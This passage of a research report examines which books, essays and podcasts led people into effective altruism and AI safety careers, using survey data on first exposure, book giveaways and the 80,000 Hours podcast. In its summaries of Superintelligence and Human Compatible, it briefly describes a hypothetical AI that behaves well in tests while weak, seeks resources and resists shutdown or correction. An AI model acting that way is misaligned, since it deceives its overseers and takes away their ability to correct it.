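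Credit for personal contact was much more spread out. Open Philanthropy found that no more than two respondents named the same person as having introduced them to the ideas. A funder can more easily pay for extra copies of a book than for more personal introductions, though it can support groups where people might meet someone who introduces them to the ideas.

### A flatter spread than the funder expected

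Before the survey, Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few efforts to bring people into the field had mattered over 100 times more than the rest. If that were true, a funder should look for those few and mostly ignore everything else.

The results don't fit that picture. Suppose one of the 34 influences had scored 100 points for every point that each of the other 33 scored. Its share of the total would be

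$$\frac{100}{100 + 33} \approx 75\%$$

and three such influences would together have taken about 91%. In fact no influence got more than 10% of the points. An equal split would have given each about 3%, so the leader did at most three or four times better than average. The best influences scored about 40 times as many points as the worst, which is still a large difference, but many of those in between did respectably.

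The points scale may have somewhat understated the differences between influences, since someone who owed an entire career to one book and almost nothing to a blog could give the book at most ten times as many points. Influences could still have ended up more than 100 times apart if one had helped far more people than another, but none did.

A bigger problem is that the list left out nearly all the failures, such as blogs with almost no readers and podcasts that ended after a few episodes. Open Philanthropy chose 34 influences that it already thought might matter. The list did include the successes, since the unprompted answers turned up no popular influence that was missing from it. The closest was Wait But Why, a blog that was important to just a few respondents. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal writes that the results of making content are "fairly heavy-tailed",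 and that most people who try it should expect not to reach many people.

Both claims can be true, because no single work dominates among those that have already succeeded, while the best of everything people have attempted may well have done thousands of times more than the typical attempt. The first comparison is more relevant to a funder choosing between established projects, and the second to someone deciding whether to start a podcast.

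Credit also appears to be spread across many sources in the funder's 2023 survey. Among their top four influences, 25% of respondents named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% named the movement's EA Global and EAGx conferences, and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. MacAskill's writing got 5%, and Singer's, Bostrom's and Ord's got 4% each. Together with Scott Alexander's writing and the blog Cold Takes, these five authors received 106 mentions, against 82 for university groups, though some people probably named more than one author. No podcast or YouTube channel is listed separately among the common answers, which include items named by only five people, but some listeners to the 80,000 Hours podcast may have simply written "80,000 Hours".

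### What credit for 80,000 Hours means

80,000 Hours does well in all of these surveys, but its share depends enormously on the question.

| Survey | Question or measure | 80,000 Hours' share |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours users, 2022 | Most influential resource for their career | 61% |
| EA Survey, 2024 | Important for getting involved | 59.2% |
| Funder's survey, 2023 | Top four influences, no list | 20% |
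| EA Survey, 2024 | First exposure | 15.8% |
| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | Share of all impact points | 10% at most |

The highest figure comes from 80,000 Hours' own users. In 2022 80,000 Hours invited anyone who had ever interacted with it to take a survey of about 20 minutes, in which every question was optional. At least 1,021 people responded, since that many said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. It advertised the survey in its newsletter, on its podcast and website, and on social media. It also emailed people it had advised, people it had turned down for advice, and people who had told staff that it helped them get a job.

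When asked which other organisations, people or books had influenced their careers, 59% of respondents chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. When they had to pick the single most influential resource, 61% chose 80,000 Hours and 7% chose the Centre. 80,000 Hours was expected to come first given how it recruited respondents, so it is more surprising that almost four in ten did not choose it. When they found 80,000 Hours, 61% had already heard of effective altruism. This is consistent with the EA Survey, where far more people call 80,000 Hours important than say they first heard of the movement there.

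The same users also rated the Centre's own programmes. 64% called the EA Forum influential, and 44% said the same of the EA Global conferences. But when asked which had influenced them most, 48% chose the conferences and 25% the Forum. The samples were small, but more people seem to get something from reading, while those who go to a conference often get more from it.

The name "80,000 Hours" also covers several different activities. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025, 17 of its 50 staff worked on the podcast, videos and website, and 12 on advice calls, the job board and headhunting. It also gave away 32,312 books in 2024.

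People spend more time on 80,000 Hours' podcast than on its website, but more of them credit the website with helping them. In 2024 they spent about 375,000 hours on the podcast and about 157,000 on the website. In that year's EA Survey, about 16% of respondents said the website had recently helped them do good, compared with about 13% for the podcast, 11% for the job board and 5% for advice calls. The figure for advice calls is high given that far fewer people use them than the website. The 266 people whose career changes met 80,000 Hours' own test in 2022 also most often called the website decisive.

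Open Philanthropy counted 80,000 Hours as an organisation, but everyone it recorded as first hearing of the ideas through 80,000 Hours did so by reading its website. Moving all of 80,000 Hours' points to written works would raise the share for written works from 20–30% to at most 40%, and organisations would still have at least half. The right correction is smaller, because some of those points were for advice calls and the job board.

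## Popular books and long essays

Most people who discover effective altruism through a book do so through one about giving to charity. In the 2024 EA Survey, 111 people said which book had introduced them to the movement. MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* was the most common single title, with 33 mentions. Singer's books had 43 in total, including ten from people who named only the author. Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* had five, the fewest of the leading titles, so each of the well-known books on AI presumably had at most five.

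Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* has the same three titles in front.

| Book that introduced people to effective altruism | 2019 (139 people) | 2024 (111 people) |
|---|---|---|
| *Doing Good Better* | 35% | 29.7% |
| *The Life You Can Save* | 22% | 20.7% |
| *The Most Good You Can Do* | 19% | 9% |
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | not reported | 4.5% |

The figure for the Harry Potter novel is too low because many of its readers chose LessWrong, which was a separate option. In 2019, about 14 of the 58 people who explained a LessWrong answer (24%) mentioned the novel, more than named *The Most Good You Can Do* in 2024. In *EA Survey 2022*, the novel came third, behind Singer's books (counted together) and *Doing Good Better*.

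Rethink Priorities also counted mentions of authors in 2024, this time including articles and blog posts. Singer got 34.7% of mentions and MacAskill 18.9%, far ahead of Yudkowsky (3.7%), the psychologist Steven Pinker (3.2%) and Scott Alexander (2.6%). Most of Alexander's readers chose a separate survey option for his blog. Singer's share also leaves out people who encountered his ideas in a lecture or talk. In 2019, when Rethink Priorities searched the written answers under every option, his name appeared in 17.6% of them, more than anything else.

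Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" was mentioned much more often than any other article, but even it had only 13 mentions in 2022 and six in 2024. Next in 2024, with three mentions each, were a *New Yorker* profile of MacAskill and assorted articles about Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist donor later convicted of fraud. Apart from Alexander's blog, no single blog had more than four mentions, so the rest of the short writing brings people in through many different pieces, each mentioned by only a few people. Among Alexander's posts, "Nobody Is Perfect, Everything Is Commensurable", which argues for giving away a tenth of one's income, stands out. Six of the 35 people who explained a Slate Star Codex answer in 2019 (the blog's name at the time) cited it.

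### How a book can matter without introducing anyone

Counting only first exposures would understate Bostrom's role. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of people in longtermist work, his writings and Yudkowsky's scored near the top alongside Singer's, but respondents seldom named Bostrom as their introduction. More of them had first met the ideas in a school or university class than through him, and classes accounted for only about 4% of the sample, or roughly nine people.

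The wording of the EA Survey is part of the explanation. Respondents are asked where they first heard of effective altruism, and *Superintelligence* is about AI, so someone who read Bostrom in 2015 and heard of effective altruism from a friend in 2016 should tick "personal contact". This can't be the full explanation, because Open Philanthropy asked a broader question that also covered neighbouring ideas, including Bostrom's on human extinction, and he still introduced few people. But 13 of the 217 respondents volunteered that they had found two sets of ideas separately, often Bostrom's work and effective altruism, and only later learned of the connection. Open Philanthropy hadn't asked about this, so it probably happened to more than 13.

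The order in which people read things probably matters more. A long philosophical book on controlling machines mostly attracts readers who already have some reason to care about the subject, often because of an earlier book, friend or group. Suppose 1,000 people come into the movement through MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, 100 of them later read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and 20 of those go into AI safety because it persuaded them. If asked what first brought them into the movement, all 20 would name MacAskill's book, but if asked what changed their minds on AI, they might all name Bostrom's. If none of them would have read *Superintelligence* without reading *Doing Good Better*, both books were necessary, but neither answer would show this.

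### Singer and MacAskill on giving

Singer's argument has barely changed since 1972. If you walked past a child drowning in a shallow pond, you would wade in, even if it ruined your shoes. Singer argues that distance makes no moral difference, so if the price of a pair of shoes could save a child abroad, you ought to give that too. *The Life You Can Save* applies the argument to ordinary household budgets, and *The Most Good You Can Do* describes people who live by it.

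*The Life You Can Save* is one of the few books here with usable figures on reach. The original edition sold about 45,000 copies in its first ten years. Singer's charity of the same name then distributed about as many free copies of the tenth-anniversary edition in six months. The two figures aren't equivalent, because paying for a book shows that someone wants it, and a free download may never be opened.

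Open Philanthropy's first-exposure count probably understates Singer's influence on careers. Open Philanthropy credited him only when his work led people directly to the movement, as his TED talk did for some. He got no credit for several respondents who had read *Animal Liberation* or the famine essay years before finding effective altruism by another route. His work scored near the top on the broader measures, which are a better guide to his influence. The respondents were in longtermist work, so at least some of his readers moved beyond famine relief.

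MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* sets out questions to ask before giving money or choosing a job. How many people benefit, and by how much? Is the area neglected? What would have happened otherwise? Someone who applies the last question to a medical career may conclude that an extra doctor in a rich country with plenty of doctors saves fewer lives than one might expect. The same reasoning can lead a reader from medicine to AI safety, though the book does little to encourage that move. In Open Philanthropy's sample, about twice as many people first met the ideas through *Doing Good Better* as through MacAskill's podcast interviews, but the numbers were tiny.

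### Yudkowsky's novel and essays

In Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Harry, raised by a scientist, arrives at Hogwarts determined to test magic by experiment. The novel is mostly a very long lesson in noticing one's own bad reasoning, and it addresses AI safety only indirectly. Yudkowsky had already set out the same lessons directly in the Sequences, a long series of blog essays on rationality that also cover the dangers of AI. Readers who wanted more after the novel could find the essays, and people arguing about them, on LessWrong.

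A somewhat larger share of respondents had come in through LessWrong or Yudkowsky's novel in Open Philanthropy's survey than in the EA Survey. That fits the idea that his readers were especially likely to end up in longtermist jobs. The difference might also be due to how respondents were chosen, because the advisers who nominated them would have noticed newcomers in their own circles first.

Rose asked respondents to credit LessWrong separately from Yudkowsky's own writing, and LessWrong scored less consistently than his writing did. If respondents followed the instruction, the credit Yudkowsky received is for his writing and excludes the forum he founded. Respondents to the funder's 2023 survey also named him more often than any other author. Neither survey separates his fan fiction novel from the Sequences, so we can't tell how many of these careers began with the novel.

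### *Superintelligence* and Wait But Why

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that you can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence, so a machine far cleverer than any person could pursue a goal nobody would endorse. Almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. While it is weak, behaving well may serve its goal best, so good behaviour in tests is little evidence of what it will do once it is strong. Bostrom concludes that people would have to work out how to control such a machine before building it, because they might not get a second attempt.

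Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached the *New York Times* list of bestselling science books in 2014, which shows that it sold well for a serious work of philosophy but not how many people read it. The best evidence on careers is the credit Bostrom received in the 2020 survey, but that covers everything he had written, including years of papers on extinction risk. AI safety researchers also name the book in interviews.

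Some of Bostrom's influence was indirect. In 2015 Tim Urban published a two-part essay on superintelligence on his blog, Wait But Why. It had stick-figure drawings and frequent swearing, and could be read in an evening. Urban drew on Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil to explain why AI might quickly surpass human ability and why the result could be either extinction or something close to immortality.

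Wait But Why, which respondents named unprompted in Open Philanthropy's survey, did better as an introduction to the ideas. Half as many respondents first met the ideas through the blog as through Giving What We Can, an entire organisation, and Open Philanthropy called the blog surprisingly effective. Some respondents cited the essay on AI, and others cited Urban's later post on choosing a career, which links to 80,000 Hours.

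That link makes the blog's influence hard to measure in the EA Survey. Of the 92 people who explained an 80,000 Hours answer in 2019, five mentioned Wait But Why, and Rethink Priorities still counted them under 80,000 Hours. Wait But Why was among the three most-named blogs in 2022 but not in 2024. So few people mentioned it that the change could be chance, though an essay from 2015 will also have fewer new readers each year. The survey undercounts Bostrom's influence in the same way, because somebody persuaded by Urban's essay was persuaded largely by Bostrom's argument and may never have opened his book.

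### *The Precipice*, *Human Compatible* and *What We Owe the Future*

Ord argues in *The Precipice* that humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself before becoming wise enough to avoid it. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. AI accounts for the largest share of that risk, followed by engineered pandemics at one in thirty, while asteroids and volcanoes are much less likely causes. Because he compares AI with other dangers on a single scale, the book suits readers like Hanna, who accept that extinction would be terrible but need convincing that AI is a likely cause.

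At least one person whom experienced movement-builders rated as very promising became highly involved in longtermism within a few months, mainly through reading Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. There is little evidence beyond anecdotes like this. The book came out too late for Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey to capture much of its effect. In the 2023 survey, Ord's writing drew level with Bostrom's and Singer's, a respectable result for an author whose main book was three years old.

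*Human Compatible* (2019) is by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. He thinks his field has been wrong from the start to build machines that pursue fixed objectives. If the designers get an objective slightly wrong, a capable enough machine will pursue it anyway and resist attempts to correct it. Russell would instead build machines that are unsure what people want and have to learn it from what people do. If someone reached for the off switch, such a machine would take that as evidence that it was doing something unwanted, and so would have a reason to let itself be switched off.

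*Human Compatible* might be most persuasive to computer scientists, who could dismiss Bostrom as an outsider but not Russell. This is a guess that the surveys can't test. The book isn't among the leading titles in the 2022 or 2024 EA Surveys, but many of the readers it was best placed to persuade would have no reason to fill in a survey of effective altruists.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that future people matter, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that people alive today can make their lives better or worse. He worries about extinction and about value lock-in, where one set of values becomes permanent. AI could cause lock-in by letting whoever controls it stay in power indefinitely.

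*What We Owe the Future* was a *New York Times* bestseller and got far more publicity than anything the movement had published before, but there is very little evidence of its effect on careers. Respondents to the funder's 2023 survey gave MacAskill's writing some credit, but the book was then so recent that most of the credit is probably for his earlier work. In the 2024 EA Survey, two years after publication, it was not among the books that most often introduced people to the movement. *Doing Good Better*, by then nine years old, led that list. Perhaps many buyers of the newer book already knew the movement, or perhaps readers who agreed with it had little idea what to do next, whereas *Doing Good Better* ends with advice about money and jobs.

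### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares make the most alarming case of any of these authors, and they write for people with no background in the subject. Companies grow modern AI systems through training rather than writing them line by line, and they cannot choose precisely what a system will end up wanting. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system much more intelligent than people would want things incompatible with human survival, and would get them. They call for an international halt to the development of such systems.

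*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also became a *New York Times* bestseller, but so far only its sales are known. It came out after all of the surveys. Newcomers take years to come to advisers' attention, so a survey like Open Philanthropy's would be unlikely to pick up many of the book's readers before 2027. A count of careers may also miss the effect Yudkowsky and Soares intended. If they want governments to stop the building of superintelligence, a reader who lobbies a legislator but keeps their old job has done what the book recommends. Some people will hear the argument without reading the book, since 80,000 Hours said in its update for late 2025 that its video team was making a video about it.

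### What happens to free copies

Outreach organisations have long given books away to try to get around the problem of sales. 80,000 Hours runs the largest scheme covered here. It gave out 45,026 books in 2022, 45,459 in 2023 and 32,312 in 2024, a total of 122,797. Anyone who joins its newsletter can ask for a free paperback, postage included. The organisation has offered *The Precipice*, *What We Owe the Future*, *Doing Good Better* and its own career guide. It tries to refuse orders that seem to come from websites listing free goods, and has sometimes suspended the offer when too many people asked.

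When 80,000 Hours followed up a mailing of *The Precipice* after a month, 15% of recipients said they had read all of it, and about 7% more said they had read at least half. At that rate, people would have finished about 18,000 of the 122,797 books within a month. Others presumably finished later.

Between 2017 and 2019, Effective Altruism New Zealand posted 1,244 copies of *Doing Good Better* to people who requested one, most of whom knew little or nothing about effective altruism, and emailed them a survey three months later. Of the 298 who responded, about half had finished the book and 84% had read at least part of it.

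In the survey, 29% of readers said the book had made them reconsider their career path. That is roughly 65 people, or one for every 19 copies sent, and people who liked the book were probably more likely to reply. The survey asked only whether readers were reconsidering, and nobody followed up to find out who had changed jobs or gone into AI safety.

The donation figures give a rough idea of how far such answers can be trusted. Readers said they intended to give effective charities more, by about NZ$56 a year per book sent. The group also checked which recipients had started giving through its own charitable trust and found NZ$28 in donations per book in the first year, against a cost of NZ$20 per book. The trust's records miss gifts made elsewhere, so readers' answers may have been more accurate than this suggests. But some people who order a free book about charity would have started giving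 anyway.

In the same survey, 222 people said the book had led them to introduce others to effective altruism, 1,363 people in all. The average was six each and the median three, so a few enthusiasts made many of the introductions. Any of those 1,363 people who later joined the movement would probably have reported in the EA Survey that they heard of it from a friend.

A smaller experiment on TikTok went less well. A staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism and two others made short videos offering *Doing Good Better*. The videos had about 150,000 views and brought in 359 orders, about 320 of them from a single video in which Bankman-Fried danced. Of the 58 people who answered a follow-up survey, 35 had read some of the book, six had changed or increased their donations, four had become more involved in effective altruism, and one had become more sceptical of people doing good. None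 described a large change that was clearly due to the book. The organiser also checked the orders against applications to the Centre's programmes and found three people who appeared in both, one of whom had applied two months before ordering.

None of these evaluations had a comparison group or looked at students separately, although students are the people whose careers a book could most easily redirect. An organiser could create a comparison group at little expense by sending a book immediately to a random half of the people who request it and three months later to the rest, and asking everyone about their plans just before the second batch goes out. Any difference between the groups would be the book's effect over those three months. Measuring whether anyone took a different job would require a delay of years, and few people would wait that long for a book.

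80,000 Hours kept its book giveaway when it cut back on advertising, because the disappointing results came from the advertisements. Even if a recipient never opens the book, the organisation gains a newsletter subscriber. The newsletter grew from 279,037 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 562,535 two years later. If a subscriber changes career after years of reading the emails, it will be hard to tell how much the book contributed.

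### The 80,000 Hours career guide

The 80,000 Hours career guide began online and became a self-published book in 2017, which the organisation says reached about 60,000 readers. When a second online edition came out in 2023, newsletter sign-ups in the first month were 212% higher than in the month before. Over the first six months, the time people spent on the site each week rose by about 30%. These are increases in reach, and launch publicity must account for some of the rise in sign-ups.

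In May 2026 Penguin Random House published a thoroughly revised version as *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*. Its author, Benjamin Todd, co-founded the organisation 80,000 Hours. He tells readers to ignore the advice to follow their passion, and instead to get good at something that helps others and look for problems that are large, neglected and solvable. Todd added new material on the risks of AI and on which skills will keep their value as it improves, but most of the book is general career advice. The organisation considered writing a new book about careers in the age of AI, which it thought might well have been more popular, but decided against it because it would have taken about four times as long.

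Penguin, the British publisher of *80,000 Hours*, hoped the book would reach around 200,000 readers within two years. The early signs are good but are weak evidence of whether it will. Penguin describes the book on its website as an instant *Sunday Times* bestseller. However, when the organisation 80,000 Hours asked supporters to order early, it explained that bestseller lists mostly count advance orders as first-week sales. A place on a list can therefore partly reflect how many loyal readers an organisation already had. In a short, favourable notice, a reviewer for the trade magazine Publishers Weekly called the book "deeply researched" and thought Todd used data convincingly to challenge conventional wisdom.

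80,000 Hours' *We’ve Been Blown Away by the Support for Our Book Launch* collects praise from the first week, including stories of changed careers. Max Farrens had been heading for a job at a large technology company when the career guide and coaching from 80,000 Hours persuaded him to become general manager of the Dwarkesh Podcast, an interview programme. He doubts he would be there otherwise. Jared Wilhelm left the US government after more than two decades, unsure what to do next. A Pentagon colleague told him about 80,000 Hours. Wilhelm read its career reviews, spoke to its advisers, read the book and moved into AI governance.

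80,000 Hours picked these stories, and both men were describing earlier editions, since the new one had only just appeared. Both also had one-on-one advice, so neither case shows what the book does by itself. Wilhelm's friend at the Pentagon deserves some of the credit too, which isn't unusual. 80,000 Hours says that about a third of the people whose careers it changed most had first heard of it from a friend or through the effective altruism community.

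Friends may also be the best way to distribute the book. hazza (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of gifting the 80000 Hours book*, describes giving copies to four friends after graduating, and estimates what one such gift is worth. Suppose half of the friends read it, a tenth of those readers take up effective altruism, and a fifth of those do as much good as someone who gives away 10% of a $50,000 salary for five years, which comes to $25,000. The expected value of one copy is then

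$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 \times \$25{,}000 = \$250$$

or more than ten times its price. hazza calls this conservative, but every number in it is a guess. Half is far above the 22% or so who had read most of *The Precipice* a month after 80,000 Hours posted it, though people may well feel more obliged to read a present from a friend. The figure of a tenth is close to the four in 35 TikTok readers who became more involved, and well below the 31% of New Zealand respondents who said the book had made them consider themselves part of the movement. But those people had asked for a book on effective altruism. Nobody has measured the rate among friends who didn't, and the answer is proportional to it.

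The calculation is also about donations, and some people might value a reader who goes into AI safety at much more than $25,000, others at much less. Todd doesn't insist that readers do so, so it is uncertain how many will. Nick Laing, who was thinking of recommending the book to friends in their twenties and thirties, asked hazza how strongly it leans towards AI, since most of them would never want to work on it. hazza replied that Todd gives losing control of AI as his best guess at the world's most pressing problem, but also considers pandemics, animal welfare and global health, and says the ranking could change.

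## Podcasts

Some podcasts introduce people to effective altruism or AI safety, while others mostly keep people interested who already know about these ideas. People who first hear of effective altruism on a podcast usually do so, as Hanna did, on a general-interest show with a guest from the movement. The movement's own best-known show, the 80,000 Hours Podcast, introduces few people to the ideas, but many who are already involved say it has helped them.

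### Sam Harris and other general-interest hosts

In the 2024 EA Survey, 136 people said they first heard of effective altruism on a podcast. About half of them named *Making Sense*, an interview show by Sam Harris, an American writer on philosophy, religion and the mind.

| Podcast | People | Share of the 136 |
|---|---|---|
| *Making Sense* (Sam Harris) | 69 | 50.7% |
| *The Tim Ferriss Show* | 12 | 8.8% |
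| *Rationally Speaking* (Julia Galef) | 10 | 7.4% |
| *The Ezra Klein Show* | 7 | 5.1% |
| All other shows | 20 | 14.7% |
| No show named | 18 | 13.2% |

Ferriss interviews successful people about their habits, and Klein is a political journalist. Of the four named shows, only Galef's, which is about reasoning, has close ties to the movement.

Harris's show introduced more of the respondents than any book did, and more than all of Singer's books together.

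Harris's share of podcast answers has hardly changed, from about 60% in 2020 and 62.6% in 2022 to 58% (69 of 118) in 2024. The 2024 figure leaves out 18 people who named no show, because the 2022 count covered only answers in which the survey team could identify the show. Including them would lower his 2024 share to 51%. He also accounted for roughly 4% of all respondents in both 2022 and 2024. These figures don't show that he is still bringing people in at the same rate, because Rethink Priorities asks everyone who takes the survey, including people who arrived years ago. Among the newest members in 2024, podcasts of every kind had become less important.

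Harris's influence was clearest in 2020, when he interviewed MacAskill, publicly took Giving What We Can's pledge, and also signed up his company. Rethink Priorities found that podcasts had introduced 15.2% of the people who got involved that year, almost as many as personal contact (17.1%) or 80,000 Hours (16.5%). It attributed 59% of the podcast cases to Harris. His show therefore introduced about 9% of the year's newcomers, more than half as many as all of 80,000 Hours' activities. That figure is slightly too low, because nine respondents, who had gotten involved in various years, ticked "other" and wrote in Harris's name.

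A sudden jump is better evidence that a podcast made a difference than a steady share would be. If Harris's listeners had all been about to hear of effective altruism from friends, podcasts' share probably would not have risen so sharply in the year he publicly took the pledge. He may still have reached some people who would have found the movement in 2021 or 2022 anyway. The pandemic is another possible cause. In the discussion of its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours recalled a large spike in visits to its website in early 2020, which it attributed partly to its Covid articles and partly to people being at home with more time online. People at home may also have listened to more podcasts, but that wouldn't explain why so many of them named the same one.

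Counts of newcomers can also easily be too high, because they include people who will soon lose interest and leave. Some of Harris's listeners clearly did stay, since about half of those who named him in the 2022 survey were highly engaged in the movement by then. How many took jobs in AI safety is unknown. The pledge is a promise to give money, so a listener who followed Harris's example would have become a donor without changing jobs.

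Several others can claim some of the credit for the "Sam Harris effect". Giving What We Can says it did a lot of work behind the scenes on Harris's pledge, and MacAskill, the guest, co-founded both Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. When a respondent ticks "podcast", the survey doesn't record these contributions. Guest appearances often create this problem because they depend on both the movement's speaker and the host's audience.

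In 80,000 Hours' 2022 survey of its users, Harris's podcast *Making Sense* and his meditation app, Waking Up, were among the most common write-in answers to where people had first heard of effective altruism. However, 80,000 Hours had advertised the survey to a Reddit forum for Harris's followers, which would raise the number of these answers. Another common answer was 80,000 Hours' paid sponsorships, including in newsletters such as Ferriss's, so Ferriss probably brought in some people through advertising as well as his interviews.

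Only about 2% of the people in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of longtermists first met the ideas through a podcast, but the survey was too early to include the people Harris brought in that year. It is fairer to compare them with EA Survey respondents who had joined before 2017, 3% of whom named a podcast. The 2% is only four or five people, too few to distinguish it from 3%. So there is no sign that early podcast listeners were less likely than others to reach longtermist careers, and the 2020 survey can't be used to judge the much larger group who came later.

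### The 80,000 Hours Podcast

Following the 80,000 Hours Podcast takes much more time. Play Podcasts' directory page, *80,000 Hours Podcast*, lists 338 episodes released by June 2026, with a median length of two hours and twenty minutes. Rob Wiblin has hosted most of them, and moved to the podcast full time in 2021. Luisa Rodriguez later joined him, and by August 2026 TuneIn's *80,000 Hours Podcast* listed two more hosts, Zershaaneh Qureshi and Tom Reed. The EA Forum wiki's entry, *80,000 Hours Podcast*, lists Singer, MacAskill, Ord and Russell among the guests, so a listener can get the arguments of several of the books without reading them.

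Few people would choose a three-hour conversation about AI policy as their introduction to the subject. In 2021, alongside the episode *Mike Berkowitz on keeping the U.S. a liberal democratic country*, 80,000 Hours announced a separate feed called "Effective Altruism: An Introduction", with ten selected episodes and new introductions. The main show still brings in few people directly. The survey team's 2022 podcast count included people who had ticked "80,000 Hours" and then mentioned its podcast, but Harris still accounted for 62.6% of the total.

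80,000 Hours first measured its podcast's audience by downloads and plays, which rose from 87,600 in 2017 to 517,100 in 2018. It warned that these figures hugely overstated the audience because they included bots, episodes that phones downloaded automatically and nobody played, and people who listened for only a few seconds. Hours of listening are a better measure, and it has published estimates of them since 2020. The last column below divides the hours by the number of subscribers.

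| Year | Interviews | Hours of listening | Subscribers | Hours per subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 128,881 | 32,369 | 4.0 |
| 2021 | 29 | 195,902 | 41,190 | 4.8 |
| 2022 | 33 | 275,194 | 60,738 | 4.5 |
| 2023 | 31 | 306,205 | 78,445 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 45 | 374,880 | 99,416 | 3.8 |

Listening almost tripled in four years because the number of subscribers tripled, while hours per subscriber stayed at around four a year, less than two typical episodes. Probably very few people listen for close to that average, since many subscribers never listen, some listeners don't subscribe, and a minority must listen a great deal. Someone who heard all 45 interviews in 2024 would have spent about 100 hours on them, so roughly 3,700 such listeners would account for the year's total. If the podcast changes careers mainly by keeping people thinking about the same problems for months, the number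 of regular listeners matters much more than the number of subscribers.

### The move to video

In late 2024 the podcast team began planning its interviews primarily as videos. YouTube supplied 20% of the podcast's engagement time that year, or about 75,000 hours. The remaining 300,000 hours were close to the total for 2023, so almost all the growth came from video. By June 2025 YouTube's share had reached 64%, and the podcast was on course for about 560,000 hours that year.

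80,000 Hours thought the growth on YouTube might be "less exciting" than the same growth elsewhere, because YouTube viewers may be less engaged. Michelle Hutchinson, who had moved from running the advice calls to leading the podcast's strategy, explained part of the difference in *Changes to the 80k podcast* (2025). As far as the team could tell, YouTube viewers rarely find a new episode through a subscription to the channel. YouTube recommends it to them, often when they have never heard of the show. Hutchinson accepted that these viewers might be a much worse audience, in which case the team might make fewer episodes and spend longer on each.

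In the same discussion, Wiblin suggested that an interview covering familiar arguments about AI may bore regular listeners, but if it is very good, YouTube may show it to people who have never heard those arguments, and some will be persuaded. The podcast would then do some of what Harris did in 2020. It is too early to tell whether this is happening. 80,000 Hours estimates that people take one to four years to change their plans after engaging with it, so most plan changes among mid-2025 viewers would come between 2026 and 2029.

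The 80,000 Hours podcast had about 127,000 subscribers in November 2025. The audience figures for 2026 are vaguer. In August 2026, De Santis wrote in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that the interviews reach "tens of thousands of people", and that people who work for governments and major AI companies often tell the team the show helps them do their jobs. One of the advertised jobs included evaluating the impact of individual episodes, so the team evidently still wants to know more about which ones matter after nine years and more than 300 episodes.

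### What listeners credit it with

Rethink Priorities has asked about the show in three surveys. In 2020, 20.6% of respondents counted the podcast among the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact. The figure was 11% in 2022 and about 13% in 2024. The audience was growing throughout, so most of the drop probably comes from a change to the question, which from 2022 asked only about the previous 12 months.

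80,000 Hours refers many people to the EA Survey, but this seems to affect the podcast's figure less than one might expect. Excluding everyone it referred in 2022 lowered the podcast's figure from 11% to 9.3% and the website's from 14.6% to 10.4%.

The podcast ranks highest among people close to careers in reducing global catastrophic risks. Hutchinson reports that in the funder's 2023 survey, 45% of those whom 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced said the podcast was an important part of that influence. No other 80,000 Hours programme had a higher share, whereas the website ranks first in the EA Survey. If these are the same people as the 20% who named 80,000 Hours among their top four influences, the podcast was important for about 30 of the 329 respondents. Its high ranking in this group fits the idea that it mostly deepens an existing commitment, since people on their way to such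 careers have more reason to spend a hundred hours on interviews about them. Long listening may also make people especially loyal to a show, so that they credit it generously.

80,000 Hours' own surveys are more open to this objection because it recruits respondents on the podcast. In one episode, it asked listeners to fill in its annual impact survey, explaining that it and its donors needed to know whether services "like this podcast" were helping people enough to continue. Listeners who love the show and hear that its future may depend on their answers are likely to credit it when they are unsure whether it helped them.

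Testimony about single episodes is scarcer and tends to be about ideas. One listener, who posts as HillaryfromCanada, told Hutchinson that four interviews were "now baked into how I think about things": Ajeya Cotra on dividing resources between different worldviews, Rachel Glennerster on designing markets, Karen Levy on running and evaluating programmes, and Hugh White on American foreign policy. The listener does not mention changing jobs, and none of the four topics is AI safety.

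Qureshi comes closest to crediting the podcast with her career. In *Big reveal*, her introduction as a new host, she recalls that when she first heard the podcast, she thought Rodriguez had "an incredibly cool job" and wished she could do it. She began working on AI risks in late 2023, spent a year researching when transformative AI might arrive, and then joined 80,000 Hours as a writer. The podcast evidently gave her an idea of what people could do in the field, but she doesn't say that it led her there.

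### What the focus on AI may cost

Hutchinson expected about 80% of episodes to be about AI for the foreseeable future. Several long-standing listeners disliked the change. Matt Lerner wrote that he listened much less, partly because he already thought about AI all day at work, and that he no longer shared many episodes with friends outside the movement. He argued that people who would have listened to three hours on vaccines, subscribed, and learned about AI later would now never start. Another listener had recommended the show to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since the change. A third, who works in AI and cares about safety, also preferred the older mix of topics.

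These few complaints come from people who cared enough to comment, and they don't show that the audience as a whole shrank. But Lerner's point about vaccines is good and matches how people have often reached AI safety, through another cause. 80,000 Hours could also easily lose recommendations from regular listeners without noticing, because a friend who later joined the movement might well have put "personal contact" in the EA Survey.

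Wiblin largely agreed. He thought the show had moved too far from what people liked about it, and said he needed less predictable guests and a wider range of topics. He also defended making the show less interesting in general if that made it more useful to people who make decisions about AI. Hutchinson gave a similar reason for paying less attention to university students, who take longer to reach jobs where they can act on what they hear. That makes sense for an organisation that expects AGI soon, but students can also change their career plans most easily.

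### Other podcasts about AI

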